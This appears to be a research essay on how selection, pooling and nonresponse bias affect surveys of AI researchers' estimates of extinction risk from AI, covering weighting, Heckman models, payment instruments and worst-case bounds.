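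The 71% also conflicts with the survey's overall result. Only 38% of the 2,704 people who answered, or about 1,030, gave a probability of at least 10%. About 210 of them were among the 621 who had thought less, and if the 71% were correct, about 790 would be people who had thought more. That would leave about 30 among the other 970 or so respondents, most of whom had presumably given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought. The 71% is probably an error, and Grace and colleagues cite the table containing it when they remark that people who have thought more about AI risks seem to give higher numbers. If the medians are correct, the association appears in the extinction questions but not in the typical answer to the question about outcomes.

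Anyone can check this, because Grace and colleagues published the anonymised answers and AI Impacts lists a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open-source code. The most useful calculation would be the median estimate of extinction risk among people who chose "a lot", whom the preprint combines with those who chose "a great deal". More than 800 people chose "a lot", and very few of them were safety researchers. If their median were still 9%, safety researchers could not be the explanation, although selective response still could.

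### Field's survey of 111 experts

In a smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how well they knew four safety concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with the concepts. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it, in which case explaining the concepts better might change minds. But the sample mixed safety researchers with others, so the pooling problem applies.

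#### Recruitment

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people. Most had published machine learning papers at NeurIPS, about 100 were PhD students, and about 20 were LinkedIn connections. Field also sent it to safety researchers who had taken part in ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge. They make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Field carried out the project as an ERA:AI fellow, and the fellowship paid for it.

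The general researchers and the safety researchers came from different sources. The ratio between them depended on how many NeurIPS authors and fellows Field contacted and how willing each group was to help, so it is not an estimate of the ratio among AI researchers as a whole. Fellows of one programme have probably read many of the same texts, which would make them more familiar with the four concepts than safety researchers in general.

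Participants had a much better idea of the survey's topic than ESPAI's participants did. The consent form stated that the survey would assess their familiarity with "AI and AI safety concepts" and that they would read an excerpt about a threat from AI or something related. People who knew nothing about AI safety or thought the field was nonsense might have declined, so familiarity and concern could both have affected who took part.

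#### Response and drop-out

The 111 respondents are 10% of the 1,090 people emailed. Field calls this rate uncertain because it can be calculated precisely only for people who learned of the survey by email. Separate rates for each source would be more informative, but the paper does not give them. For example, if 30 fellows received the survey and eight answered, their response rate would be 27%, compared with just under 10% for everyone else.

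Only 87 people reached the last third of Field's survey. The other 22% had dropped out, compared with about 5% over the whole of the 2023 ESPAI. Field's participants had to read a passage partway through, which may have bored or annoyed some of them.

Field grouped respondents by what they said they were currently working on. According to the paper, 66.3% were academic researchers, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. These percentages match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, but don't fit a total of all 111 respondents, so about 25 seem to have no recorded occupation.

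The group averages suggest even smaller numbers. On all nine statements, the safety researchers' average is consistent with seven respondents (1.86, for example, is 13 ÷ 7), and the industry average with 14. Much of what the paper reports about safety researchers therefore appears to describe seven people, most of them probably from one fellowship.

#### The link between familiarity and concern

Field did not publish risk estimates, so "concern" here means how far respondents agreed or disagreed with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents who were more familiar with *instrumental convergence* tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern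 as strong, but it accounts for only 5% of the variation in answers. With around 100 answers, the correlation's 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.41 to −0.04.

The abstract also understates how much the experts knew. It gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results section, 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. About 16% more knew a little, and the remaining 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

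Pooling could account for almost the whole correlation. The seven safety researchers gave the statement that risks are overstated an average of 1.57, while everyone else averaged about 3.27, a gap of 1.7. The paper shows each group's familiarity in a chart without giving exact averages, so the other half of the calculation needs assumptions. Suppose that familiarity, which Field scored from 0 to 4, has a standard deviation of 1.3, and that safety researchers score 2.5 points higher than the others. The statement about risks has a standard deviation of 1.19. With seven safety researchers among 86 people, and no correlation at all within either group, the pooled correlation would be:

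−(0.081 × 0.919 × 2.5 × 1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.21

Field also reports that 15% of people familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans) agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of people less familiar with it. About 23% of the sample counted as familiar. If 87 people answered, about 20 were familiar with it, and three of them agreed.

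None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed. Their average was 1.29, so their answers added up to 9, and a single "agree", which counts as 4, would have brought the total to at least 10. If all seven were among the 20 people familiar with scalable oversight, then three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. Excluding the seven would then reduce the difference between the familiar and the unfamiliar from 26 to 18 points. The difference would still be in the direction Field describes, but with 13 people, the confidence interval for the 23% runs from 5% to 54%, which includes the 41% found among the unfamiliar.

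#### The analyses that would settle it

Field could test whether pooling produced the link by calculating the correlation among academics alone. They are the largest group, and this would exclude self-described safety researchers. A regression of concern on both familiarity and occupation would use more of the data. Field could also repeat the analysis without anyone recruited through the fellowship, whatever occupation they gave. The paper reports none of these analyses. It gives average opinions by group and how many academics had little or no knowledge of each concept, but its correlations between familiarity and opinions pool all respondents.

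Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond and suggests that splitting participants into three groups may partly mitigate this. The split helps with average opinions, since the academics' score of 3.27 on whether risks are overstated excludes safety researchers, but it doesn't reduce any bias in a correlation calculated across all the groups.

The analysis of academics alone might not be conclusive either. The sample seems to have included about 55 academics, which gives only about a 40% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.23. Field would need nearly 150 for an 80% chance. A correlation of about −0.23 among the academics would show that pooling wasn't necessary to produce it, but a correlation near zero would still be compatible with a true correlation of that size.

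The survey also tested whether exposure to the arguments raises concern, using an experiment that avoids the pooling problem. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts and compared their opinions before and after. Three were warnings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on AI systems with the wrong goals, the technologist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on the near future of AI. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had an effect. With about 22 readers per text, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and reading one short passage is much less exposure than knowing a literature.

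### Surveys of safety organisations

Some surveys avoid the mixture by inviting only people who work on AI risk. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists two. One went to about 117 people "working on long-term AI risk", of whom 44 (about 38%) responded. Its author wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. At five other organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and FHI, a representative passed the survey on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work.

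The other survey went to 135 people, mostly researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations and some who worked independently. Of these, 75 (56%) responded. The survey asked which scenarios for an existential catastrophe were most likely, but did not estimate the probability of one.

In both surveys, the organisers or their contacts decided who counted as a safety researcher, mainly by employer, so respondents did not have to describe themselves as one. This makes it clearer whom the surveys describe, but neither can show whether safety researchers are more concerned than others, because the organisers invited no comparison group. Comparing their results with ESPAI's would not solve this. The survey with 44 answers asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for reasons connected with AI. That could happen without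 extinction or anything like it, so a higher number there would not necessarily mean greater concern.

The response rates are more useful as a rough guide to how much more willing safety researchers might be to answer a survey about their own subject. Suppose that 1% of ESPAI's invitees work on safety, and that 56% of them respond, compared with 15% of everyone else. Safety researchers would then make up 3.6% of respondents, and the correlation in the pooling example would rise from 0.07 in the population to 0.20 in the sample. The real difference in response rates is probably smaller, because a request from a colleague is harder to ignore than an email sent to 20,000 people.

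### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to report each group separately, which avoids having to decide how many people from each group to include in an average. Müller and Bostrom did this for their four groups of experts in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Grace and colleagues summarise a more recent example, a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, gave a median probability of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, and experts on existential risk in general gave 4.75%.

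Small groups limit what such comparisons can show. The tournament had only 15 general existential-risk experts, and the 95% confidence interval for their median is 1.9% to 14%. The interval for the AI experts is 0.49% to 10%, so the data do not show which group was more worried. Separate averages also don't show whether familiarity and concern are correlated within a group, so organisers would have to publish each group's correlation as well.

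*Stratified sampling* means dividing the population into groups and drawing a separate sample from each. Organisers could invite enough safety researchers to study them properly, know the response rate in each group, and use population weights to combine the groups in their true proportions. Without the weights, stratified sampling can make the pooled estimate worse. If 200 safety researchers and 1,000 others answered, the pooled correlation in the example would be 0.49, even if both groups were sampled carefully. Field's fellows were in effect a separate stratum, and Field could still analyse them as one if the data include how each person was recruited.

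A *group term* in a regression gives safety researchers their own baseline:

risk estimate = a + b × familiarity + c × (1 for safety researchers, 0 for others)

In the pooling example, b is zero and c is 22 points, whether safety researchers are 3% or 20% of the sample. The regression uses everyone's answers and removes the false correlation, as long as familiarity has the same effect in both groups. If each step of familiarity adds 2 points for ordinary researchers and nothing for safety researchers, b again depends on the mixture and is about 1.9 with 3% safety researchers and 1.6 with 20%. The analyst then needs to estimate a separate slope for each group, which takes more data.

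Excluding safety researchers removes the problem without a regression and is suitable when the question is about other AI researchers. In the example, the mean risk estimate falls to 8% and the correlation falls to zero. But the average no longer describes all AI researchers, since safety researchers are part of the field. Excluding them for being too worried makes a survey no more representative than excluding sceptics would.

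Excluding safety researchers also requires an accurate list of them. If they make up 20% of the sample and the analyst removes only four out of five, the rest will make up nearly 5% of the remaining sample, which is enough to produce a correlation of 0.25.

Excluding safety researchers, or adding a group term to the model, can remove a real effect. Suppose 100 researchers study the arguments about AI risk, and 40 find them convincing and move into safety research. The other 60 stay in their old jobs and none of them is concerned, compared with 10% of colleagues who never studied the arguments. Studying the arguments made people more worried, but a survey that excluded safety researchers would show that those who had studied them were less worried, because it would leave out the 40 who were convinced.

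Safety researchers should be included in their true proportion when a survey measures how concerned AI researchers are in general. They should be analyzed separately when the question is whether familiarity is correlated with concern among other researchers. None of these remedies is enough to show whether learning the arguments causes concern. An experiment like Field's, but with longer texts and many more people, would be better evidence.

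### Deciding who is a safety researcher

All four remedies depend on how the analyst identifies safety researchers, and the category is vague. ESPAI's questionnaire defines safety research as work aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI systems. Its examples include making machine learning algorithms easier for humans to interpret, if the purpose is safety, and one version of the question adds reducing bias in AI models. Two people could do the same interpretability work and classify it differently, because one does it to prevent a catastrophe and the other to debug software.

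Field asked respondents what "best describes" their current work, with academic researcher and safety researcher as separate options. A professor who studies AI safety fits both. If the more worried of these professors choose "safety researcher" and the less worried choose "academic researcher", the two groups will differ in concern partly because the professors sorted themselves by concern.

Suppose a survey includes 100 interpretability researchers, half of whom estimate the risk at 25% and half at 5%. Their mean is 15%, the same as that of the 900 other respondents, so working on interpretability is not associated with concern. Now suppose 40 of the 50 interpretability researchers who gave the higher estimate call themselves safety researchers, but only 10 of the 50 who gave the lower one do.

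If the analyst reports the groups separately, the self-described safety researchers will have a mean risk estimate of 21%, although their field as a whole is no more worried than any other. If the analyst excludes them, the remaining interpretability researchers will have a mean of 9%, and the exclusion will make interpretability researchers seem 6 points less worried than everyone else.

Assigning people to groups from public information, such as their employer or publications, avoids relying on how they answered a survey question. Concern about AI may still have influenced what they chose to work on. People can also be assigned to the wrong group. According to AI Impacts, the organisers of the 2022 tournament invited one of its own researchers, Zach Stein-Perlman, as an AI expert, although he was not one. Such errors are less harmful if they are unrelated to how worried people are.

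ESPAI's organisers already build their invitation list from publications, so they could classify authors by the subjects of their papers before sending any invitations. Neither the decision to respond nor the answers could then influence who counted as a safety researcher.

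## Weighting and selection models

Organisers who know a trait of everyone they invited can use it to adjust the results after the survey closes. *Weighting* counts some answers more than others, so that the respondents resemble the invited population. Organisers can also use *selection models* to try to estimate how much opinion itself affected who answered.

### How weighting works

*Inverse-propensity weighting* uses each respondent's probability of answering. Analysts estimate this probability from traits they know for everyone invited, usually with a logistic regression, and weight each respondent by 1 divided by it. With p for the estimated propensity and y for the risk estimate:

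weighted mean = sum of (y ÷ p) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ p)

If 9.2% of invited industry researchers respond and 17.5% of other invitees do, each industry respondent represents about 10.9 invited people and each other respondent represents about 5.7.

ESPAI's organisers could not run this regression on their full list because they looked up only 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Respondents made up 39% of that sample, compared with 15% of the full list. An analyst would have to weight each respondent in the sample by 7.5 and each nonrespondent by 27 to restore the true proportions.

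*Post-stratification* is simpler. The analyst divides people into groups called *cells* and gives everyone in a cell the same weight:

weight = cell's share of those invited ÷ cell's share of respondents

If industry researchers are 30% of those invited and 18.3% of respondents, each gets a weight of 30 ÷ 18.3 = 1.64, and everyone else gets 70 ÷ 81.7 = 0.86. Inverse-propensity weighting gives the same ratio between the two weights.

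Post-stratification on many traits leaves some cells with very few respondents. Sector, region, gender and citations, with two categories each, make 16 cells. If the four traits were unrelated and 20% of those invited had at least 1,000 citations, a sample of 1,321 would include about one highly cited woman who worked in industry and had studied in Asia, and her answers would represent around 50 invited people.

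*Raking* avoids this by matching one trait at a time. Suppose 183 of 1,000 respondents work in industry and 388 studied in Asia, compared with 300 and 462 of every 1,000 people invited. The analyst first weights the respondents so that the industry and non-industry groups total 300 and 700. The regional totals are still wrong, so the analyst adjusts those next. This slightly changes the sector totals, so the analyst repeats both steps until both traits match.

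| | Respondents | Sector matched | Region matched | Sector matched again | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, Asia | 73 | 120 | 142 | 142 | 1.94 |
| Industry, elsewhere | 110 | 180 | 159 | 158 | 1.44 |
| Not industry, Asia | 315 | 270 | 320 | 320 | 1.02 |
| Not industry, elsewhere | 502 | 430 | 379 | 380 | 0.76 |

Raking needs only the overall share of each trait, not the share of each combination. It assumes either that the traits' effects on response multiply or that their effects on opinion add up. If researchers from Asia who work in industry were far less willing to answer than the separate effects of the two traits would imply, and also had unusual opinions, a weight of 1.94 would be too low for them.

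More importantly, all three methods assume that respondents and nonrespondents in the same cell hold the same views on average. (In inverse-propensity weighting, a "cell" is everyone with the same estimated propensity to respond.) Statisticians call such nonresponse *ignorable*, because an analyst who knows the cells can ignore why people didn't answer.

### Reweighting the 2023 ESPAI

Each group's raw weight is the inverse of its relative response rate in the 2023 survey. People in industry answered at 61% of the overall rate, so their raw weight is 1 ÷ 0.61 = 1.64. The raw weight is 1.52 for women, 1.45 for people with at least 1,000 citations and 1.19 for people from Asia.

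Two of these figures are in doubt. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that people in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the base rate. In the October 2025 journal version, they wrote instead that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and they made the same change to the sentence about women. With a 15% response rate, the new wording implies a weight of 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 0.61 = 1.54 for industry and 1.44 for women.

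Neither the wording nor the weight affects the median extinction risk, because industry and academic respondents both had a median of 5%. At least half of each group answered 5% or less and at least half answered 5% or more, so the same is true of any mixture of the two. Only people who belong to neither group could shift the weighted median. The mean could still change, because groups with the same median can have different means.

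Weighting by region raises the estimate, because the median was 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. Grace and colleagues give the region of undergraduate study for 1,609 people who forecast when machines would outperform humans at every task, and 624 of them (38.8%) had studied in Asia. Giving them a weight of 1.19 raises their share to 46.2%. The effect on the estimate is the change in the group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups.

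In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%. Suppose the share was 55% among those who had studied in Asia and 42% among everyone else. Weighting would then raise the overall share by 7.4% of the 13-point gap, or about 1 point, to 48%. The gap would have to be about 41 points for weighting to raise the share past half and the median to 10%.

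Reweighting would also shift the forecasts of when machines will surpass humans. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected this 11 years earlier than the others, so giving them 7.4 percentage points more weight would bring the combined forecast forward by a little less than a year. AI Impacts concludes that an unbiased survey would show AI arriving sooner and posing more risk. That direction is right if the sample is biased only by region, but the correction is small.

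Even this correction depends on which people the 84% describes. Both versions of the paper apply it to "people in Asia", but AI Impacts' later FAQ applies it to people who did their undergraduate study there. The medians are grouped by place of study. A researcher who took a first degree in Beijing and now works in California belongs to the Asian group by place of study but not by residence. If the 84% refers to where people live now, an analyst cannot combine it with these medians, because the weights would be applied to the wrong people.

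The weights are also estimates. If 38.8% of the 369 respondents were from Asia, the 95% confidence interval for the Asian weight would run from about 1.04 to 1.36, so the true adjustment could be negligible or nearly double the one above.

Weighting by region raises the share of respondents who give at least a 10% risk, but weighting by other traits, such as gender, could lower it. Women expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. If women are 10% of those invited and 6.6% of respondents, and the share who give at least a 10% risk is 20 points lower among women than among men, weighting by gender would lower the overall share by about 0.7 points, cancelling most of the increase from weighting by region.

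The effect of weighting by seniority depends on how the analyst measures seniority. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of all participants gave at least a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome. The figure was 59.0% among people with 1,000 or more citations, so giving them more weight would barely change the overall figure. But it was 51.4% among people who had worked in their field for at least ten years, and 48.0% among those with at least twenty. If people with at least ten years' experience were 30% of those invited but 20% of respondents, weighting by experience would lower the overall figure by about 0.8 points. The organisers compared PhD start years for respondents and nonrespondents but published no response figures by start year, so nobody outside the project can calculate this weight.

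### The cost in precision

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few people's answers count for more. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of unweighted answers that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

For the 1,609 people above, weighting by region gives an effective sample size of about 1,573, a loss of 2%. Weighting by sector reduces the effective sample size more because the weights are less equal. If 18.3% of the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question have a weight of 1.64 and the rest have a weight of 0.86, the effective sample size is about 1,210.

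The losses from weighting on each trait multiply when the weights are combined. If an analyst weighted by sector, region, gender and citations together, and the four traits were unrelated, the 1,321 answers would give as much information as about 1,125 unweighted answers. The answers had a standard deviation of 23 points, so the standard error of the mean would rise from 0.63 to 0.69 points. This increase is small, but so are the changes these weights would make. A respondent with all four underrepresented traits would have a weight of 4.3, over six times that of someone with none. Whether one such person answered 90% or 0% would have little effect on the overall mean but could easily sway a comparison between small groups.

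### Selection on concern within a cell

Weighting changes how much each cell counts but doesn't change the mix of opinions within it. Suppose 40% of people in every cell are concerned, and concerned people are twice as likely as others to respond (a selection ratio of 2). Then 57% of respondents in every cell are concerned, and any weighted average of the cells is also 57%.

Weighting can even make the result worse. Suppose that organisers invite 700 junior and 300 senior researchers, and that 40% of each group is concerned. Among the juniors, 20% answer, whether or not they are concerned. Seniors are busier and need a reason to answer, so 10% of the concerned seniors answer but only 5% of the others do. The survey receives answers from 140 juniors, 56 of them concerned, and 21 seniors, 12 of them concerned. The table compares the true share of concerned researchers with the survey's results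 before and after weighting by seniority.

| | Truth | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned share | 40% | 42% | 45% |
| Odds ratio, senior compared with junior | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation between seniority and concern | 0 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The sample has too few seniors, so the analyst has increased the weight of those who answered. But their opinions are the least typical of their group, so the error in the average more than doubles. The odds ratio stays at 2 because the weighting multiplies the numbers of concerned and unconcerned seniors by the same factor. The correlation coefficient moves further from zero because it also depends on the size of each group.

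To correct for selection on concern, analysts would have to weight by a variable that predicts concern and is known for everyone invited. Answers about how much thought people have given to smarter-than-human machines cannot be used, since only respondents gave them. Signatures on public letters about AI risk could be used, but they are too rare to help much. If 2% of those invited had signed, and signatories responded at a rate of 20% against 15% overall, they would be 2.7% of respondents. Even if all of them were concerned, compared with 40% of the other respondents, weighting them back to 2% would lower the overall share who are concerned by only 0.4 percentage points.

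Demographic weights would not correct for selection on opinion, and the direction of that selection is unclear. Critics of ESPAI usually suspect that it over-represents worried researchers, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be true, since a person who expects AI to become very powerful may be both more hopeful and more worried than one who does not.

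### The Heckman model

James Heckman developed the best-known alternative to weighting, the selection model, in the 1970s. He was studying wages, which economists can observe only for people who have jobs. People who could earn little may decide not to work, so the average observed wage is higher than the average would be if everyone worked. Surveys have the same problem if people with low risk estimates decide not to answer.

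The model has two equations. The first describes a person's willingness to respond, and the person answers if it is above zero:

willingness = a + b × trait + c × instrument + u

The second describes the risk estimate, which the survey records only for people who answer:

risk estimate = d + f × trait + e

Here u and e stand for everything else that affects willingness and opinion. The model assumes that both follow a bell curve and lets them have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is zero, people's unexplained willingness to answer is unrelated to their opinions, and the analyst can fit the second equation to the respondents as it stands. If ρ is positive, people who are unusually willing to answer also tend to be unusually worried.

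The *instrument* is a variable that affects whether people respond but does not affect their risk estimates, so it appears only in the first equation.

Heckman showed that among respondents, the average risk estimate is:

d + f × trait + ρ × σ × λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of e. The last factor, λ, is how much more willing than average the respondents are, in standard deviations of u. It depends only on the response rate and rises as the rate falls, from 0.80 at a rate of 50% to 1.55 at 15%.

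Under this model, a difference in response rates alone can distort a comparison between groups. If 9.2% of industry researchers and 17.5% of others answer, λ is 1.80 for industry and 1.47 for the rest. With a σ of 20 points and a ρ of 0.2, selection would raise the industry average by 1.3 points more than the average for others. The two groups could then appear equally worried even if industry researchers were slightly less worried. This result comes from the form of the model, not from data on nonrespondents. If concern instead doubled everyone's probability of answering, as in the multiplicative pattern described earlier, the odds ratio between sector and concern would be correct despite the different response rates.

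The model can in principle work without an instrument, but the results are then fragile. A trait such as working in industry would affect the respondents' average both directly through f and indirectly through λ. If the model has only one such trait, the analyst cannot separate the two effects. If the trait has many values, such as years of experience, the analyst can separate them only by relying on the slight curve in the relationship between λ and the trait. The estimate of ρ then depends almost entirely on the assumption of bell curves. Risk estimates fit that assumption poorly, since they cluster at round numbers like 5% and 10% and have a long tail of higher values.

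A good instrument is hard to find among people's existing characteristics. Living far from the organisers' university or having a busy job might affect response, but either might also correlate with views of AI. Organisers can solve this by creating the instrument themselves.

### Payments and reminders as instruments

If organisers offer payment to a random subset of the people they invite, those offered it and those not offered it have the same opinions on average, but the offer makes the first group more likely to respond. As long as the offer doesn't also change what people say, any difference between the two groups' answers beyond chance must come from who chose to respond. Randomly sending some people one reminder and others four would work the same way. ESPAI's 2023 reminders can't be used for this because the organisers sent them to everyone on a fixed schedule.

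Michael Bailey, a political scientist at Georgetown University, has argued for this approach in election polling, including in his book *Polling at a Crossroads* (2024). He calls such variables *randomised response instruments*. The similarly named "randomised response technique" is a different method, in which people use a coin or a die to hide their answers to embarrassing questions. Bailey objects that ordinary weighting assumes away the most important possibility, that people decide whether to answer because of the opinion the poll is measuring.

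Bailey analyzed a 2019 national survey by combining a model of who responds with a model of what they answer, in a way that keeps the result valid if either model is correct. He found signs of selection on opinion in some subgroups. In the Midwest, the conventionally weighted estimate of support for Donald Trump was about 10 points lower than the estimate that used the instrument.

The 2023 payment pilot, which offered $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000, was an instrument of this kind. The organisers used it only to compare response rates. To use it to study opinions, they would have to separate the answers that arrived before 15 October, because after that they offered the money to the unpaid group too. Until then, payment was the only planned difference between the groups, since both had received one reminder, on 13 October.

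Grace and colleagues do not report the response rate in either group. Suppose that it was 10% without payment and 15% with it, which makes λ 1.755 and 1.554. Suppose also that the average risk estimate was 18% in the unpaid group and 17% in the paid one. If m is the true mean, the Heckman model gives two equations:

18 = m + ρσ × 1.755

17 = m + ρσ × 1.554

Subtracting one equation from the other gives ρσ = 1 ÷ 0.201, or about 5, so the true mean is 18 − 1.755 × 5, or about 9%. The one-point difference between the groups therefore implies that the survey's average risk estimate is nearly double the true average.

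The correction also magnifies chance differences between the two groups. With about 90 answers in one group and 140 in the other, and a standard deviation of 23 points, the margin of error on the corrected mean would be around ±50 points, which is too wide to estimate nonrespondents' views from the pilot.

Turning the whole survey into an experiment would make the corrected estimate much more precise. If half of the 18,459 working addresses had received no offer and responded at 8%, while the other half had received a large offer and responded at 20%, the margin of error would fall to about 7 points, provided that all respondents answered the same extinction question. The uncorrected estimate from the 1,321 answers to the general question has a margin of only 1.2 points, but unlike the corrected estimate, it does not allow for selection on concern.

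To correct a correlation, organisers would have to make this comparison separately for people with and without the trait. For example, payment might reveal strong selection on concern among academics but none among people in industry. Each comparison would use only part of the sample, so the margins of error would be even wider.

More data would not remove the remaining assumptions. One is that payment affects only participation. It could also affect answers, if people who came for the money rushed and typed 5% or 10% without much thought. Another is that everyone falls on a single scale of willingness, with people who answer for $50 somewhere between those who answer for nothing and those who never answer. Some nonrespondents may not be on that scale. A researcher who thinks the survey is propaganda won't answer for any sum, and that researcher's opinions can't be inferred from those of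 students who wanted the money.

A simple comparison of the paid and unpaid groups avoids most of this. If the paid group is clearly less worried, concern affects who responds, whatever the shape of the distributions. This test shows the direction of the bias but not its size, and it can miss selection that payment does not change.

### Why the published results are unweighted

Surveys of AI researchers seem to rarely report weighted results. Neither version of the 2023 ESPAI paper applies nonresponse weights or discusses whether to, even though the organisers had collected most of the data they would need.

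Grace and colleagues do not say why they did not weight by demographic traits, but their other remarks suggest a reason. They found that most groups responded at similar rates, and that most demographic factors had no statistically significant association with opinions about when machines will surpass humans or how that will turn out overall. Weighting by a trait that does not predict opinion makes estimates less precise without correcting any bias. AI Impacts adds that there are too few women for their absence to affect the results much.

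This is a good defence of the 5% median, which the reweighting above would not change, but a weaker one for comparisons between groups. An unweighted correlation describes a sample that underrepresents industry researchers, women and senior people, and readers cannot tell whether that matters without seeing the weighted correlation too.

Weighted figures would also have taken little work to produce. The anonymised answers are already public, but the papers give each group's relative response, not its share of the people looked up. If the organisers published how many of the 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents worked in industry, were women, had studied in Asia or had 1,000 citations, anyone could calculate the weights. Those counts would also make clear what the 61% and 84% mean.

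## How strong selection would have to be

ESPAI's organisers cannot directly measure how much more likely worried researchers are to respond, because they know the opinions only of people who responded. But they can calculate how large the difference would have to be to overturn a result, and readers can then judge whether a difference that large is believable.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious method assumes nothing about nonrespondents. Economists call the results *Manski bounds*, after Charles Manski, who developed them. Suppose that 15% of the people invited answer a survey and that 40% of those respondents are concerned, again meaning they put the risk at 10% or higher. The true share of concerned people among everyone invited is then 6% if none of the nonrespondents are concerned and 91% if all of them are.

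lower bound = response rate × concerned share of respondents

upper bound = lower bound + nonresponse rate

The distance between the bounds equals the nonresponse rate, so inviting more people doesn't narrow it. For the 2024 ESPAI, where about 10% answered and 51% of them were concerned, the bounds are 5% and 95%. The 2023 respondents gave a mean of 16.2%, but the mean for everyone invited could be anything from 2% to 87%. Bounds on a median are useless at these response rates because most people didn't answer, and their answers could put it anywhere.

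Comparisons between groups have even wider bounds, because each group has its own missing answers. If 9.2% of industry researchers and 17.5% of others answer, and 40% of the respondents in each group are concerned, the share of all industry researchers who are concerned could be up to 87 points higher than the share of others, or up to 86 points lower. Worst-case bounds can show which group is more concerned only when a large majority of each group answers. For a 20-point gap among respondents, more than 83% of each group would have to answer.

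The bounds are this wide because they allow for response patterns that nobody expects. The true share can be 6% only if every concerned researcher answered, including any whose invitation went to spam, while about 10% of the unconcerned did. Concerned researchers would then be about 10 times as likely to answer. The upper bound requires that every unconcerned researcher answered and only 7% of the concerned did.

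### Assuming a selection ratio

An analyst can get a narrower range by assuming a value for the selection ratio, k. With p for the concerned share of respondents, the odds of concern among respondents are p ÷ (1 − p). Selection has multiplied these odds by k, so dividing by k recovers the true odds. Written as a share, the result is:

true share = p ÷ (p + k × (1 − p))

If 40% of respondents are concerned, and concerned researchers are three times as likely to answer as the rest (k = 3), the true share of concerned researchers is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 1.8), or 18%. With a 15% overall response rate, 33% of concerned researchers and 11% of the rest would have answered.

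The table applies the formula to published results. The first two columns use shares that Grace and colleagues report for 2023. The last two use Portfolio's 2024 figures, which combine the three versions of the extinction question. In the last column, k compares people who gave at least 25% with everyone else.

| Selection ratio | 2023, extremely bad outcome, at least 10% | 2023, general extinction question, at least 10% | 2024, extinction questions, at least 10% | 2024, extinction questions, at least 25% |
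|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 64% | 68% | 41% |
| 1 (as published) | 38% | 47% | 51% | 26% |
| 1.3 | 32% | 41% | 44% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 37% | 41% | 19% |
| 2 | 23% | 31% | 34% | 15% |
| 3 | 17% | 23% | 26% | 10% |
| 5 | 11% | 15% | 17% | 7% |

Even at a ratio of 3, about a quarter of researchers would have put the risk at 10% or higher in 2024. Selection therefore can't easily explain away the finding that a substantial minority of the field takes the risk seriously, though the exact size of that minority is much less certain. The first row covers the possibility that unconcerned people could be keener to respond, for example because they want to correct what they see as hype.

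The mean falls too, though the formula does not give it directly. If the 53% of respondents who gave less than 10% on the general extinction question in 2023 averaged 2%, the other 47% must have averaged about 32% to produce the published mean of 16.2%. The true mean would then be about 11% with a selection ratio of 2 and about 9% with a ratio of 3.

### How little it takes to move a median

A median can change with far less selection. It stays at or above a threshold only while at least half of the population gives that value or more. Setting the true share to one half in the formula shows that the median falls below the threshold once

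k > p ÷ (1 − p)

In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. The median of 5% would therefore be too high if people with such estimates were more than 1.37 times (0.578 ÷ 0.422) as likely to answer as people with lower ones. With a 15% response rate, that would mean 17% of the first group answered and 13% of the second. Allowing for sampling error in the 57.8%, the threshold is between about 1.3 and 1.5.

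A median of 10% is even more fragile. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If concerned researchers were 1.04 times as likely to answer as the others (10.2% versus 9.8%, for example), the true share would be about 50%, and any stronger selection would put the true median below 10%. Nobody could rule out a difference that small. Sampling error of about 2.5 points either way could put the median below 10% without any selection.

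Other majority findings would take stronger selection to overturn. In 2023, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, and people with that view would have to be 2.3 times as likely to respond as everyone else for the true share to fall to half. For the 86% who thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, the ratio is 6.1.

These tipping points do not all involve the same kind of selection. For the 5% median, the ratio compares people who gave 5% or more with people who gave a lower figure, such as 2%, and it's hard to see why putting the risk at 5% would make someone take a survey. If only the 38% who gave at least 10% were unusually keen to respond, they would have to be 1.7 times as likely to respond as everyone else for the true median to be below 5%.

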